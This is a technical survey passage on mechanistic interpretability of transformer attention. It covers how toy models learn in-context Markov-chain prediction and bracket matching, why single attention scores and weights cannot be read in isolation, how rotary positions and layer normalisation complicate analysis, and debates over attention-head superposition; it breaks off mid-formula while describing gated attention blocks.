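Max-of-four and name completion each have a fixed rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a task in which the model has to work out the rule from the text. Each training sequence comes from one of a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next of ten states depends only on the current one. The model can predict from how often each state has occurred, or from which states have followed the current one. It can also use either kind of statistic to identify the training chain that produced the sequence, then predict from that chain's transition probabilities, which are stored in its weights.

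Gibson and colleagues found a sparse circuit for each of these four strategies in a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the prediction changed. With minor alterations, models restricted to the traced circuits kept much of their performance. This is good evidence that the main connections are right, though a certified bound would be a stricter standard.

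The circuit that counts transitions is a form of induction head, and attention alone can implement it. The team reduced the transformer to an attention-only model with eight parameters plus a learned bias for each relative distance. In training, two numbers did nearly all the work:

$$A^{(1)}_{ij} \propto e^{\delta\,[\,j = i-1\,]}, \qquad A^{(2)}_{ij} \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{k \le j} A^{(1)}_{jk}\,[\,t_k = t_i\,]\Big)$$

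A bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. $\delta$ controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose previous state matches the present one. If both are zero, the heads average over the whole sequence. If both are large, the model averages over the states that followed earlier copies of the present state. For example, if the present state has been followed twice by 7 and once by 2, the model predicts 7 with probability 2/3. This reduced model showed the same sudden drop in loss as the full transformer when its induction head formed.

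Memorising a chain's transition probabilities requires the MLP layers. The first attention and MLP layers encode each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last MLP layer turns the average into a prediction. When the researchers moved this average from one sequence into another, the model's predictions followed the first sequence's chain. With enough dimensions and varied training data, this mechanism can also generalise to new chains without an induction head.

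Which circuit appears depends on the number of training chains, with a threshold at about 94. Near the threshold, it also depends on the random seed. Of 64 models trained on the same distribution and differing only in seed, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

### One task, several circuits

The strongest theoretical result of this kind comes from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studies bounded Dyck languages, or correctly nested brackets of several types up to a maximum depth. To predict a valid closing bracket, a model has to find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. A programmer would keep the open brackets on a stack, so one might expect a head that attends to the top of the stack.

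Wen and colleagues proved that no such pattern is necessary. They considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth. For predictions to be optimal at every length, a matched pair of brackets must have no net effect on what follows. Otherwise one could insert more and more matched pairs until they drowned out everything else. Under mild conditions, this requires

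$$(e_a - e_b)^T\, W_{QK}\,(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}}) = 0$$

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets $a$ and $b$ as destinations. The difference in score between an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every such destination. The value vectors of the two can then cancel.

Uniform attention satisfies the condition trivially, because it corresponds to $W_{QK} = 0$. For example, the text so far might contain an unclosed "[" and a matched pair "()". If "(" has the value vector $w$ and ")" has $-w$, the two cancel when attention averages over the start marker and the three brackets. Only the start marker and "[" still contribute, so a later layer can tell that "]" is the valid closing bracket. A model can therefore solve the task perfectly with an attention pattern that has no visible relation to the task's structure. The construction relies on a six-layer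 feed-forward network after the attention, so it doesn't directly describe attention-only models.

Wen and colleagues also proved in the same paper that setting some weights of a large random transformer to zero can, with high probability, approximate any given smaller transformer. For any one matrix in the large network, two such prunings can leave that matrix identical but produce models that compute different functions. It is therefore impossible, in general, to tell what a model does from a single matrix. These theorems show only that such networks exist, and training might still favour the readable ones.

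In one study, researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences with two types of brackets nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared distance between two models' patterns on one test sequence was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer to a simple encoding of bracket type and depth reduced the distance to 0.24. The variation therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the architecture constrains the model.

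Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, found similar variety in whole circuits. The task extends induction to a chain. If the input contains the pairs C D, B C and A B, the model must get from A to D in three steps. Muşat trained three 12-layer transformers with one head per layer, traced their circuits from the attention patterns and checked them with ablations. In each model, the first useful head links the two members of each pair, much like the previous-token head in an induction circuit. After that, the three circuits are very different. All of them use four heads, although three would be enough.

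Three models are a small sample, and four heads can be arranged in many ways across 12 layers. The max-of-four models had one head each, and all 151 learned the same algorithm. That fits the pattern in the bracket experiments, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show that the architecture is the cause.

Both theorems of Wen and colleagues apply to what they call myopic methods, which examine one component in isolation. Neither theorem rules out understanding a whole model, and they write that their results do not contradict work on complete circuits. The max-of-four proofs are an example of such work, since they use the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path together.

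Even where training reliably finds one solution, it may not be the textbook one. The MAJORITY task is to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. A standard construction sets all query and key weights to zero, so the head averages the whole string, then checks whether the average is above one half. A researcher trained a one-layer, one-head model that embedded each token as a single number and had no position vectors. In all ten runs with the Adam optimiser, the attention score was about 0.55 between equal tokens and −0.55 between different ones, so each token attended about three times as strongly to an equal token as to a different one.

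The learned solution works as well as uniform attention. The models had trained only on strings of length 11, but they were right on every test string of length 301. The learned solution may also have an advantage in training. If ones count as 1 and zeros as −1, a string of six ones and five zeros has an average of 0.09 under uniform attention, while the learned weights give 0.11, slightly further from the decision boundary. None of the ten runs came close to the uniform construction.

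## Why can single attention scores not be read on their own?

Wen and colleagues proved that one weight matrix does not, in general, reveal what a whole transformer computes, and a single entry of the QK circuit reveals even less. When a token with a very high score is added to the text, the softmax lowers every other token's attention weight, even though their scores stay the same.

Elhage and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote but did not pursue it. They described a one-layer model as a bigram table combined with several sets of skip-trigrams, and wrote that in this form "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to both statements.

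### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

His counterexample has only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model gets the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. If you know only one of the three letters, T and F are equally likely, so the model has to combine the first letter with the second, which is the exclusive-or problem.

Suppose the model consists only of bigrams and skip-trigrams. Each letter then adds a fixed amount to T's lead over F. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the first four letters of the alphabet, and $q$ for the present token Q. The four strings require

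$$a+c+q>0,\qquad b+d+q>0,\qquad a+d+q<0,\qquad b+c+q<0 .$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a+b+c+d+2q>0$, and adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d+2q<0$. These cannot both hold, so no set of skip-trigrams solves the task.

Two attention heads can solve it. Here are invented scores for the letters when each head attends from Q, along with the effect each head would have if it put all its attention on C or D. Attending to any other letter has no effect.

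| Head | A | B | C | D | Q | Effect of C | Effect of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | T +10 | F +10 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | F +10 | T +10 |

After ACQ, the exponentials in the first head are 1, 54.6 and 1, so C gets a weight of 0.96. After BCQ, they are 2,981, 54.6 and 1, and C's weight drops to 0.02. B turns off attention to C and D in this head, and A does the same in the second head.

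| Text | First head | Second head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | T +9.65 | F +0.18 | T, by 9.47 |
| ADQ | F +9.65 | T +0.18 | F, by 9.47 |
| BCQ | T +0.18 | F +9.65 | F, by 9.47 |
| BDQ | F +0.18 | T +9.65 | T, by 9.47 |

The first head's score for C is 4 in both ACQ and BCQ, but C has over 50 times as much influence in ACQ.

A single head could not do this. Multiplying T's lead over F by the softmax's denominator, as in the max-of-four proof, gives a sum with one term for each token. The denominator is positive, so the sum has the same sign as the lead. By the argument above, no such sum has the right sign for all four strings.

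Patterns with two earlier tokens instead of one would solve this task, but Shlegeris pointed out that one can construct a similar task for patterns of any fixed length, given enough heads and a large enough vocabulary. He thought a model would probably learn his two-head solution easily in training, though he did not report training one.

### Does a weight have a meaning of its own?

For Shlegeris, understanding a parameter means knowing its role without having to study the other parameters or the data. The score of 4 for C cannot be understood this way, because its effect depends on B's score of 8 and on whether B is in the text.

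Shlegeris also imagined how this might happen in a real language model. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles, using skip-trigrams that would be wrong in Python code. It could switch off in Python files by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone who read only its noun entries would expect it to be active in Python files too. Shlegeris did not claim that real heads work this way, but he was unwilling to rule it out without evidence. He concluded that interpretability researchers should accept that a model's internals depend on its data, and plan for it.

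Chris Olah, who led the 2021 work, replied that he thought of this as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins. A protein has a real tendency to bind to a particular molecule, even though another molecule that binds more strongly can get in the way. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete, but not that competition could produce behaviour like this. He added that the paper's description of skip-trigram models as independent meant that the heads were independent of each other.

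The comparison with proteins has an exact form. For two sources $j$ and $k$ and the same destination $i$,

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}} .$$

The ratio of two tokens' attention weights depends only on their two scores. After both ACQ and BCQ, the first head puts about 55 times as much attention on C as on Q. We can therefore read a first-layer head's relative preferences from the model's weights, which supports Olah. But how much attention a token gets also depends on the rest of the text, which supports Shlegeris.

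They differed more on the role of data. Olah agreed that researchers should use it, just as someone reverse engineering a program benefits from watching it run. He also accepted that the weights alone cannot show that "keep … in bay" is an error. But he mainly wanted to know whether models are safe on unfamiliar inputs, and he worried about explanations that hold on a narrow dataset and fail elsewhere. In Anthropic's early days, in what he described as a very casual investigation, he had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns, but his explanation failed when he returned to the full training data, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

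Olah thought he might prefer a toy model trained on a narrow task to a large model studied only on that task. The toy model's data all comes from the narrow task, so an explanation is more likely to be true of the model, though we may learn little from it about larger models.

### What else a one-layer model may be doing

Neel Nanda, another author of the 2021 paper, thought it was clear that one-layer models do more than skip-trigrams. He listed several things he presumed they do, without testing them:

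- A skip-trigram can weaken with distance. "Keep … in mind" is more plausible when "keep" is close by, and the head can rest on the start marker when nothing nearby matches.
- One skip-trigram can suppress another, as in Shlegeris's example.
- The model can control whether repeated tokens add up. If the start marker scores 0 and a token A scores 10, a single A already takes almost all the attention, so further copies change nothing. If the start marker scores 5 and A scores 0, one A gets 0.7% of the attention and ten get 6.3%, so the effect grows with almost every copy.
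- Tokens such as "return" and "yield" suggest that the text is code. A head can attend to them from any destination and raise the tokens that are common in code.
- A head can attend to the previous token almost regardless of the present one. This helps when a word splits into pieces, because "'t" means different things after "can" and "don".

Participants in a Redwood research programme tested how well bigrams and skip-trigrams describe real one-layer language models. Shlegeris summarised their findings informally as "somewhat but not excellently" and gave no figures. He had seen no persuasive evidence on whether this approximation is useful for interpretability.

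Olah accepted the counterexample, so the mathematical point is no longer disputed. But the informal test does not show how much of a real model's behaviour skip-trigrams miss. Shlegeris and Olah still disagree about what counts as an understandable parameter and how far an explanation may rely on one dataset.

### Measuring the competition on one text

For some heads there is a middle way, which uses a little data and then works from the weights. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes it for GPT-2 small. With layer normalisation approximated by a constant, a first-layer score is a sum of one part from the source's position and one from its token. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so for a fixed destination

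$$A_{ij} = \frac{p_j\, f(t_j)}{\sum_{m\le i} p_m\, f(t_m)} .$$

The factors $p_j$ alone determine the pattern the head would have if all the tokens in the text were identical. The denominator depends on every token, but six of the 12 first-layer heads spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, so their denominators are averages over many tokens and vary little from text to text. If the tokens were independent random draws and the head weighted 50 positions equally, the denominator's standard deviation would be about a seventh of the standard deviation of a single $f(t_j)$.

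So one can measure the denominators on one ordinary text and treat them as constants. Each earlier token then makes a fixed contribution that fades with distance and can be calculated from the weights. A follow-up, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, uses this approach to identify about 100 of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP layer as sensitive to broad context. One responds to "favour", "BBC" and "Melbourne", while "favor" and "Texas" reduce its response. These neurons respond to topics unrelated to the text used to measure the denominators.

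The approximation usually predicts whether a neuron will fire, but its values at individual positions are off by about 0.5. In two of the six heads, the denominator also shifts with the proportion of keywords in the text. The method does not suit the three heads that attend mainly to the last five tokens, because their denominators jump from one position to the next. The first post concludes that models often rely on statistical regularities that are "invisible at the weights level".

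### Scores have no fixed zero

The attention weight a score produces depends on the destination's other scores, which change with the text. Adding the same number to all of a destination's scores leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so the absolute size of a single score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 7, 5 and 5 give the weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, exactly as 2, 0 and 0 do, because adding 5 to every score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same $e^5$. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that only differences between scores matter. Multiplying the scores does change the pattern, because it changes the differences.

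Some of a model's weights have no effect for this reason. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ on the queries and keys, the score is

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T b_K .$$

The last term is the same for every source, so the softmax cancels it and the key bias has no effect on the attention pattern. The query bias does affect the pattern, because it raises the scores of some source tokens for every destination.

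The usual remedy is to subtract each row's mean. Lee (2026) does this for the scores on a given text in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*. The rows 2, 0, 0 and 7, 5, 5 both become 1.33, −0.67, −0.67. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, on a passage of Dickens, the centred score averaged about 1.5 for a token attending to itself and 6.1 for a token attending to the first token in the text, which the head attends to by default.

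A centred score depends on which tokens are included in the mean. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first token's centred score is 1.33. Adding a fourth token with a score of 8 raises the mean to 2.5 and lowers the first token's centred score to −0.5. For the QK circuit, the mean also depends on whether all 50,000 tokens count equally or in proportion to how often they occur, and weighting by frequency makes the centred scores depend on the data again.

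Centring also doesn't make scores comparable between destinations. A token that scores 5 more than every other gets 94% of the attention in a text of ten tokens but only 7% in a text of 2,000, even though its centred score is higher in the long text (almost 5, compared with 4.5). The length of the query vector matters too, since doubling it doubles all the differences in the row. Ratios of weights within one row are safe to interpret, but comparing rows requires attention weights from real texts.

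Values have a similar ambiguity. The attention weights sum to one, so a bias on the values adds the same vector to a head's output wherever the head attends. The model's behaviour does not tie that vector to any particular head. The *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation for TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, describes an option that moves all the value biases in a layer into a single output bias.

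### Queries and keys have no fixed axes

The lengths of keys and the angles between them are as arbitrary as their entries, because the query weights can compensate for any invertible change to the key weights. For example, the query $(2,3)$ gives scores of 2 and 5 with the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If we multiply the second entry of every key by 10 and divide the second entry of every query by 10, the query becomes $(2,\,0.3)$ and the keys become $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$. The scores are still 2 and 5, but the cosine between the keys, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

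Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that such cosines describe one particular set of weights, not the model's function. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, deletes keys based on how similar their directions are, so it can delete different keys for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

Gradients have the same problem. If you multiply a head's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10, the gradients of the query weights shrink tenfold and those of the key weights grow tenfold. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) warns that ranking heads by the size of their gradients may give a different order even though the model's output stays the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that the numbering of heads within a layer is also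 arbitrary.

Working with $W_{QK}$ avoids these problems. To compare individual keys, Yao and colleagues propose the distance

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^T\,\Omega\,(k_1-k_2), \qquad \Omega = \mathbb{E}\left[q q^T\right],$$

which is the average squared change in score when one key replaces the other. In the example, with only that one query, it gives $3^2 = 9$ both before and after the rescaling. The average runs over the queries that the head actually produces, so this measure also depends on a sample of text. TransformerLens can instead rewrite the two factors of each product in an "even" form. That gives everyone the same convention but does not give the individual dimensions a meaning.

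### How position enters the score

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so every first-layer attention score depends on both tokens and positions. TransformerLens can stack the token embeddings and position vectors into one matrix, which extends the QK circuit to all pairs of tokens and positions. Gross and colleagues needed little more than the token part for their max-of-four model, but the position part matters most for a head that attends to the previous token.

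Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary positions. The model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R(j-i)\, W_K\, x_j ,$$

where the rotation $R(j-i)$ depends only on how far apart the tokens are.

This restricts the freedom in queries and keys, because a change of basis must now leave the scores unchanged at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that, if all the speeds differ, the only allowed changes are rotating and rescaling each pair separately. For a head of dimension 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026) allows only rotations, which leaves 32. The individual axes within each pair are still arbitrary. The lengths of keys and the cosines between them are also arbitrary if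 the pairs can be rescaled by different amounts.

Rotary position embeddings also make the QK circuit harder to summarise. Each distance between query and key has its own matrix, rather than all distances sharing a single $W_{QK}$, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 token tables. One can plot the tables for a few distances, but the head may behave differently at others. The OV circuit does not have this problem, since the rotation applies only to queries and keys.

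### Layer normalisation rescales every path

Let $x_i$ now stand for the residual stream with its mean subtracted, and let $W_{QK}$ include the learned scales. Leaving out the learned offsets, the score with layer normalisation is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the stream at position $i$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ affects all the sources equally, so it only makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter. But $\sigma_j$ differs between sources and can change which one gets the most attention.

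In a second-layer head, $\sigma_j$ also depends on what the first layer added at position $j$. Suppose the token embedding there has length 3 and a first-layer head adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so everything the second-layer head reads from the embedding shrinks to 60% of its former size, even if the added vector contributes nothing through $W_{QK}$.

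Elhage and colleagues treat the division in each normalisation step as a variable weight on every path that passes through it. Paths that pass through the same step keep their relative sizes. Paths through different sets of layers get different weights, so one cannot simply compare virtual heads built from different layers.

In GPT-2, the division also ties position to content, because $\sigma_j$ depends on both the token and its position vector. The formula with separate factors $p_j$ and $f(t_j)$ is therefore only an approximation. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, approximate keys that separate position from content typically move about 5% of a first-layer head's attention to the wrong tokens.

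Most researchers handle the division by recording the divisor on a text and holding it fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this can cause. For each head in GPT-2 small, they calculated its direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the final LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. They then removed the head's output from the final residual stream, recalculated the divisor and measured how much the logit changed. On average, the two figures differed by 49% of the size of the effect.

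The team also removed layer normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation at a time and trained the model briefly after each step, because removing them all at once ruined it. On a filtered test set, the loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size. In the new version of GPT-2 small, the two ways of measuring a head's contribution agree exactly.

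However, the result is a slightly different model, so findings about it may not hold for the original. It can also fail badly on unusual text. The modified GPT-2 XL, the largest version, had a mean loss of 130 on unfiltered data, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

Removing layer normalisation did not improve attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a post about the same work, concludes that other non-linear parts of the model, such as the softmax and the MLP layers, must be the main source of error.

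## What happens when heads share tasks?

Training rewards a model for the sum of its heads' outputs, not for giving each task a head of its own. One head's tables can therefore be accurate and still show only part of a task, or parts of several. If a head does more than one task, researchers call it polysemantic. Several heads may also share a task that none of them does alone. Or two heads may be interchangeable, so that either can do the task if the other is missing. In simple cases, removing heads shows which arrangement a model uses:

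| Arrangement | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 does tasks X and Y | X and Y fail | no change | X and Y fail |
| The heads share task X | X fails | X fails | X fails |
| Either head can do task X | no change | no change | X fails |

Interchangeable heads are the easiest to overlook. Suppose two heads each add 5 logits to the correct answer's lead and nothing else affects it. Removing either head leaves a lead of 5, so neither seems necessary, even though the lead disappears when both are removed.

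The weights can hide this too. If two heads have the same attention pattern, their joint output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\left(W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV}\right) x_j ,$$

which depends only on the sum of their OV matrices. A combined entry of 6 could be 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 10 and −4, so a weight near zero in one head means little on its own. Wong makes a similar point about stored facts. Once a layer has more capacity than its facts require, infinitely many sets of circuits can store them.

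*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that, in a model trained on natural language, a head that looks uninterpretable may be polysemantic or part of a distributed computation. In a toy model, the researcher sets the tasks and can check how the heads divide them.

### Several tasks without superposition

A polysemantic head need not involve superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. A neuron outputs a single number, so if it responds to two unrelated things, that number alone usually can't show which one occurred. A head of dimension 64 outputs a vector with up to 64 independent directions. Take a head with

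$$W_{OV} = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T ,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles, and so are $u_1$ and $u_2$. The head could read a name along $v_1$ and write it along $u_1$, and read indentation along $v_2$ and write it along $u_2$. Neither task disturbs the other, and 62 directions are still free.

The two tasks share one attention pattern, so the head must divide its attention if it has to move a name from one token and indentation from another to the same destination. The tasks don't conflict if one occurs in novels and the other in Python code.

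Polysemanticity is an observation about a component, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three others, which apply to both neurons and heads. The features may be orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons, the model may represent them non-linearly, or it may use a compositional representation without features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an example of a non-linear representation, in which a single neuron could have the value 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C. If the outputs for A, B and C have the logits $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$, where $x$ is the neuron's value, the correct output always has the highest logit. At $x=2$, for instance, the logits are 2, 3 and 2.

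Polysemantic heads seem to be common in language models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also handle acronyms and copying. One inspection of GPT-2's heads suggested that over 90% do several tasks. By the argument above, such figures are not evidence of superposition, but they do make it risky to study a head on only one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads in large models, based on earlier tools that show how neurons and features respond across all kinds of text.

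### One source token, several answers

Anthropic researchers first described superposition across attention heads in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams, which they called OV-incoherent, had the same source token but needed different outputs, as in "A … B X" and "A … C Y".

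A single head cannot implement both. For each source token $j$, let $c_j$ be its OV entry for X minus its OV entry for Y. Multiplying X's lead by the softmax's denominator $Z$ gives

$$Z\,(\ell_X - \ell_Y) = \sum_j e^{s_j} c_j .$$

When A is absent, X and Y should be equally likely, so the sum over the other tokens has to be zero. When A is present, only its term $e^{s_A} c_A$ is left. This term has to be positive if the current token is B and negative if it is C. But the exponential is always positive and $c_A$ does not depend on the current token, so the term has the same sign in both cases.

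The argument assumes that the direct path doesn't distinguish X from Y. The models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so the direct path presumably had nothing to learn.

When a model had to learn more of these skip-trigrams than it had heads, Anthropic found that it spread them over the heads, with each skip-trigram involving at least two. The researchers interpreted this as superposition. Invented numbers show how two heads could handle a third pattern, "A … D Z", in this way. These are the effects of attending fully to A:

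| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | +4 | −4 | +3 |
| Head 1 | −4 | +4 | +3 |

From B, only head 0 attends to A, and X wins by 4 to 3. From C, only head 1 attends to A, and Y wins. From D, both heads attend to A, so their effects on X and Y cancel and Z wins with 6. More outputs could be added between these if each had its own ratio of attention between the two heads, but the winning margins would shrink.

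Someone who saw only head 0's table would expect it to favour X over Z whenever it attends to A, but that would be wrong after D. The researchers therefore advised caution when studying heads in isolation. They could draw readable diagrams only for models with few skip-trigrams.

### A simpler algorithm

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, members of the same team acknowledged that they had not understood the algorithm. They had since studied a two-head model that achieves zero loss on many such skip-trigrams without crowding patterns into heads.

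Let $g(b)$ be the vector of logits that predicts the right answer for present token $b$, assuming that A has appeared. Head 0 always attends to the present token and adds $g(b)$. Head 1 attends to A if it can find one, and otherwise to the present token. Attending to A has no effect, and attending to the present token adds $-g(b)$. If head 1 puts a weight $a$ on A and the rest on the present token, the total is

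$$g(b) - (1-a)\,g(b) = a\,g(b) .$$

When A is in the text, $a$ is close to 1 and the model makes the prediction. When A is missing, $a$ is zero, the heads' outputs cancel, and every token is equally likely. For example, if head 1 gives A a score of 20, the current token 10 and everything else 0, then in a text of 11 tokens it puts over 99.9% of its attention on A if A is there, and on the current token if not.

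| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A … B | X +10 | none | X |
| B, without A | X +10 | X −10 | none |
| A … C | Y +10 | none | Y |
| C, without A | Y +10 | Y −10 | none |

The number of heads no longer limits the number of skip-trigrams, because $g$ can hold a different answer for every present token, as far as the rank of the OV matrices allows. A model with a trainable direct path could use that path in place of head 0 and need only one head.

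Each skip-trigram still needs both heads, but the heads now have clear roles, with one predicting and the other cancelling the prediction unless A has appeared. Anthropic added that trained models don't separate the roles this cleanly, and that each head handles a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

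One critic went further and called the episode a cautionary tale. The critic argued that the original task splits naturally into two parts, and that any model with at least two heads can do it exactly. In the critic's view, the researchers hadn't yet understood the model's algorithm, and they inferred superposition because the model didn't use the units they expected. The critic suspected that the mistake came from treating one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams.

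The critic acknowledged that Anthropic had published the correction itself. Heads in trained models divide tasks untidily, which supports part of the original warning, since studying one head alone can still be misleading. But this untidiness doesn't show that the model had to fit more features than it had room for, so the criticism seems right on the narrower question of superposition.

### Working by elimination

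Two researchers in an alignment research training programme then looked for a task with the opposite difficulty. In such a task, the destination token is always the same, but what a head should copy from one source token depends on another source token. They called this OV-coherent superposition.

The inputs used a vocabulary of 12 tokens, numbered 0 to 11. Tokens 1 to 4 were signals, tokens 5 to 11 were noise, and token 0 came at the end to mark where the model should answer. Each input contained two signals, possibly the same one twice, and each of the ten unordered pairs had its own answer. The attention-only model had one layer, two heads of dimension 5 and a residual stream of 11 dimensions, and it reached perfect accuracy.

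Each head learned an order of preference and attended almost entirely to the highest-ranked signal in the text. Head 0 preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1, and head 1 had the reverse order. If head 0 attends to 3, the text can't contain a 2, so the head need not raise the answer for the pair 2 and 3. Roughly, the heads raised these answers:

| Signal attended to | Pairs raised by head 0 | Pairs raised by head 1 |
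|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 22, 23, 24, 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 33, 34, 13 | 33, 23 |
| 4 | 44, 14 | 44, 34, 24 |

For a text containing 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3 and raises 33, 34 and 13. Head 1 attends to 4 and raises 44, 34 and 24, so 34 is the only one that both heads raise.

This works for every pair. If the two signals differ, the heads attend to different ones because their preference orders are reversed, and only one pair contains both. If a signal occurs twice, both heads attend to it. Head 0's attention rules out every signal ranked above it in head 0's order, and head 1's attention rules out all the others, so only the repeated pair is left.

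The same critic objected that this was not superposition either, because one head can do the task by attending equally to all signals. In its OV circuit, each signal adds 3 to the answer in which it appears twice and 2 to the other three answers that include it. For a text with 3 and 4, averaging gives 2 for the pair 34, 1.5 each for 33 and 44, and at most 1 for the rest. For a text with 3 twice, 33 gets 3 and the next-highest answers get 2.

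One of the researchers replied that they had known of this solution and had found that it needs a head dimension of at least 4. Two heads of dimension 1 also solved the task perfectly, though they could not use this solution. But the researcher agreed that they had used the term "superposition" loosely, and said they were less impressed by the work in retrospect.

The elimination trick still matters when reading weights. An OV circuit normally seems to relate one source token to the outputs, but here its entries also depend on which other tokens must be absent for the head to attend to that token. A reader needs head 0's QK circuit to explain why attending to 4 does not raise 34 in that head.

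### Five features in two heads

A clearer test of superposition needs more features than heads. In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model built this way. The researchers created five "true attentional features", each consisting of an attention pattern and an OV matrix. The OV matrices were random but fixed, while the patterns and residual stream contents were new for every sample. All patterns and OV matrices were highly sparse. The target was the five features' combined output after a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

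The model had only two heads. It learned a two-by-five matrix that combined the five patterns into two, and it used the same matrix to combine the five OV matrices. Each feature $i$ therefore has a point $m_i$ in the plane, whose two coordinates give its share in each head. Multiplying out the heads gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_i m_{hi} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j m_{hj} W_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i W_j ,$$

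where $A_i W_j$ stands for applying feature $j$'s OV matrix to what feature $i$'s pattern fetches. The terms with $i=j$ are the ones the model needs. The others are interference, and their size depends on how far the points are from being at right angles.

At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. If five points were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each wanted term would have weight 1, and each unwanted term would have weight 0.31 or −0.81. Sparsity makes this interference tolerable, because an unwanted term matters only if pattern $i$ fetches something that $W_j$ reads. The ReLU can remove some of the negative interference.

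When the researchers plotted the five points, their arrangement strongly resembled those in Anthropic's earlier toy models of feature superposition. With dense OV matrices, the researchers mostly saw no sign of superposition.

This model avoids the earlier objection, since two heads approximate five features. But unlike a transformer, it receives the five attention patterns as inputs instead of computing them from queries and keys, and it mixes them without a softmax. It shows how heads could store features in superposition, but not that training a language model leads them to do so.

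### Gated attention blocks

When heads share tasks, one remedy is to replace them with a larger set of heads that don't. Another group trained gated attention blocks to do this on models that had learned OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Each block has twice as many heads as the original layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output.

Each head also gets a gate for every pair of destination and source tokens, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight. The gate is the dot product of an extra query and an extra key, clamped to that range. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair:

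$$\Big(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

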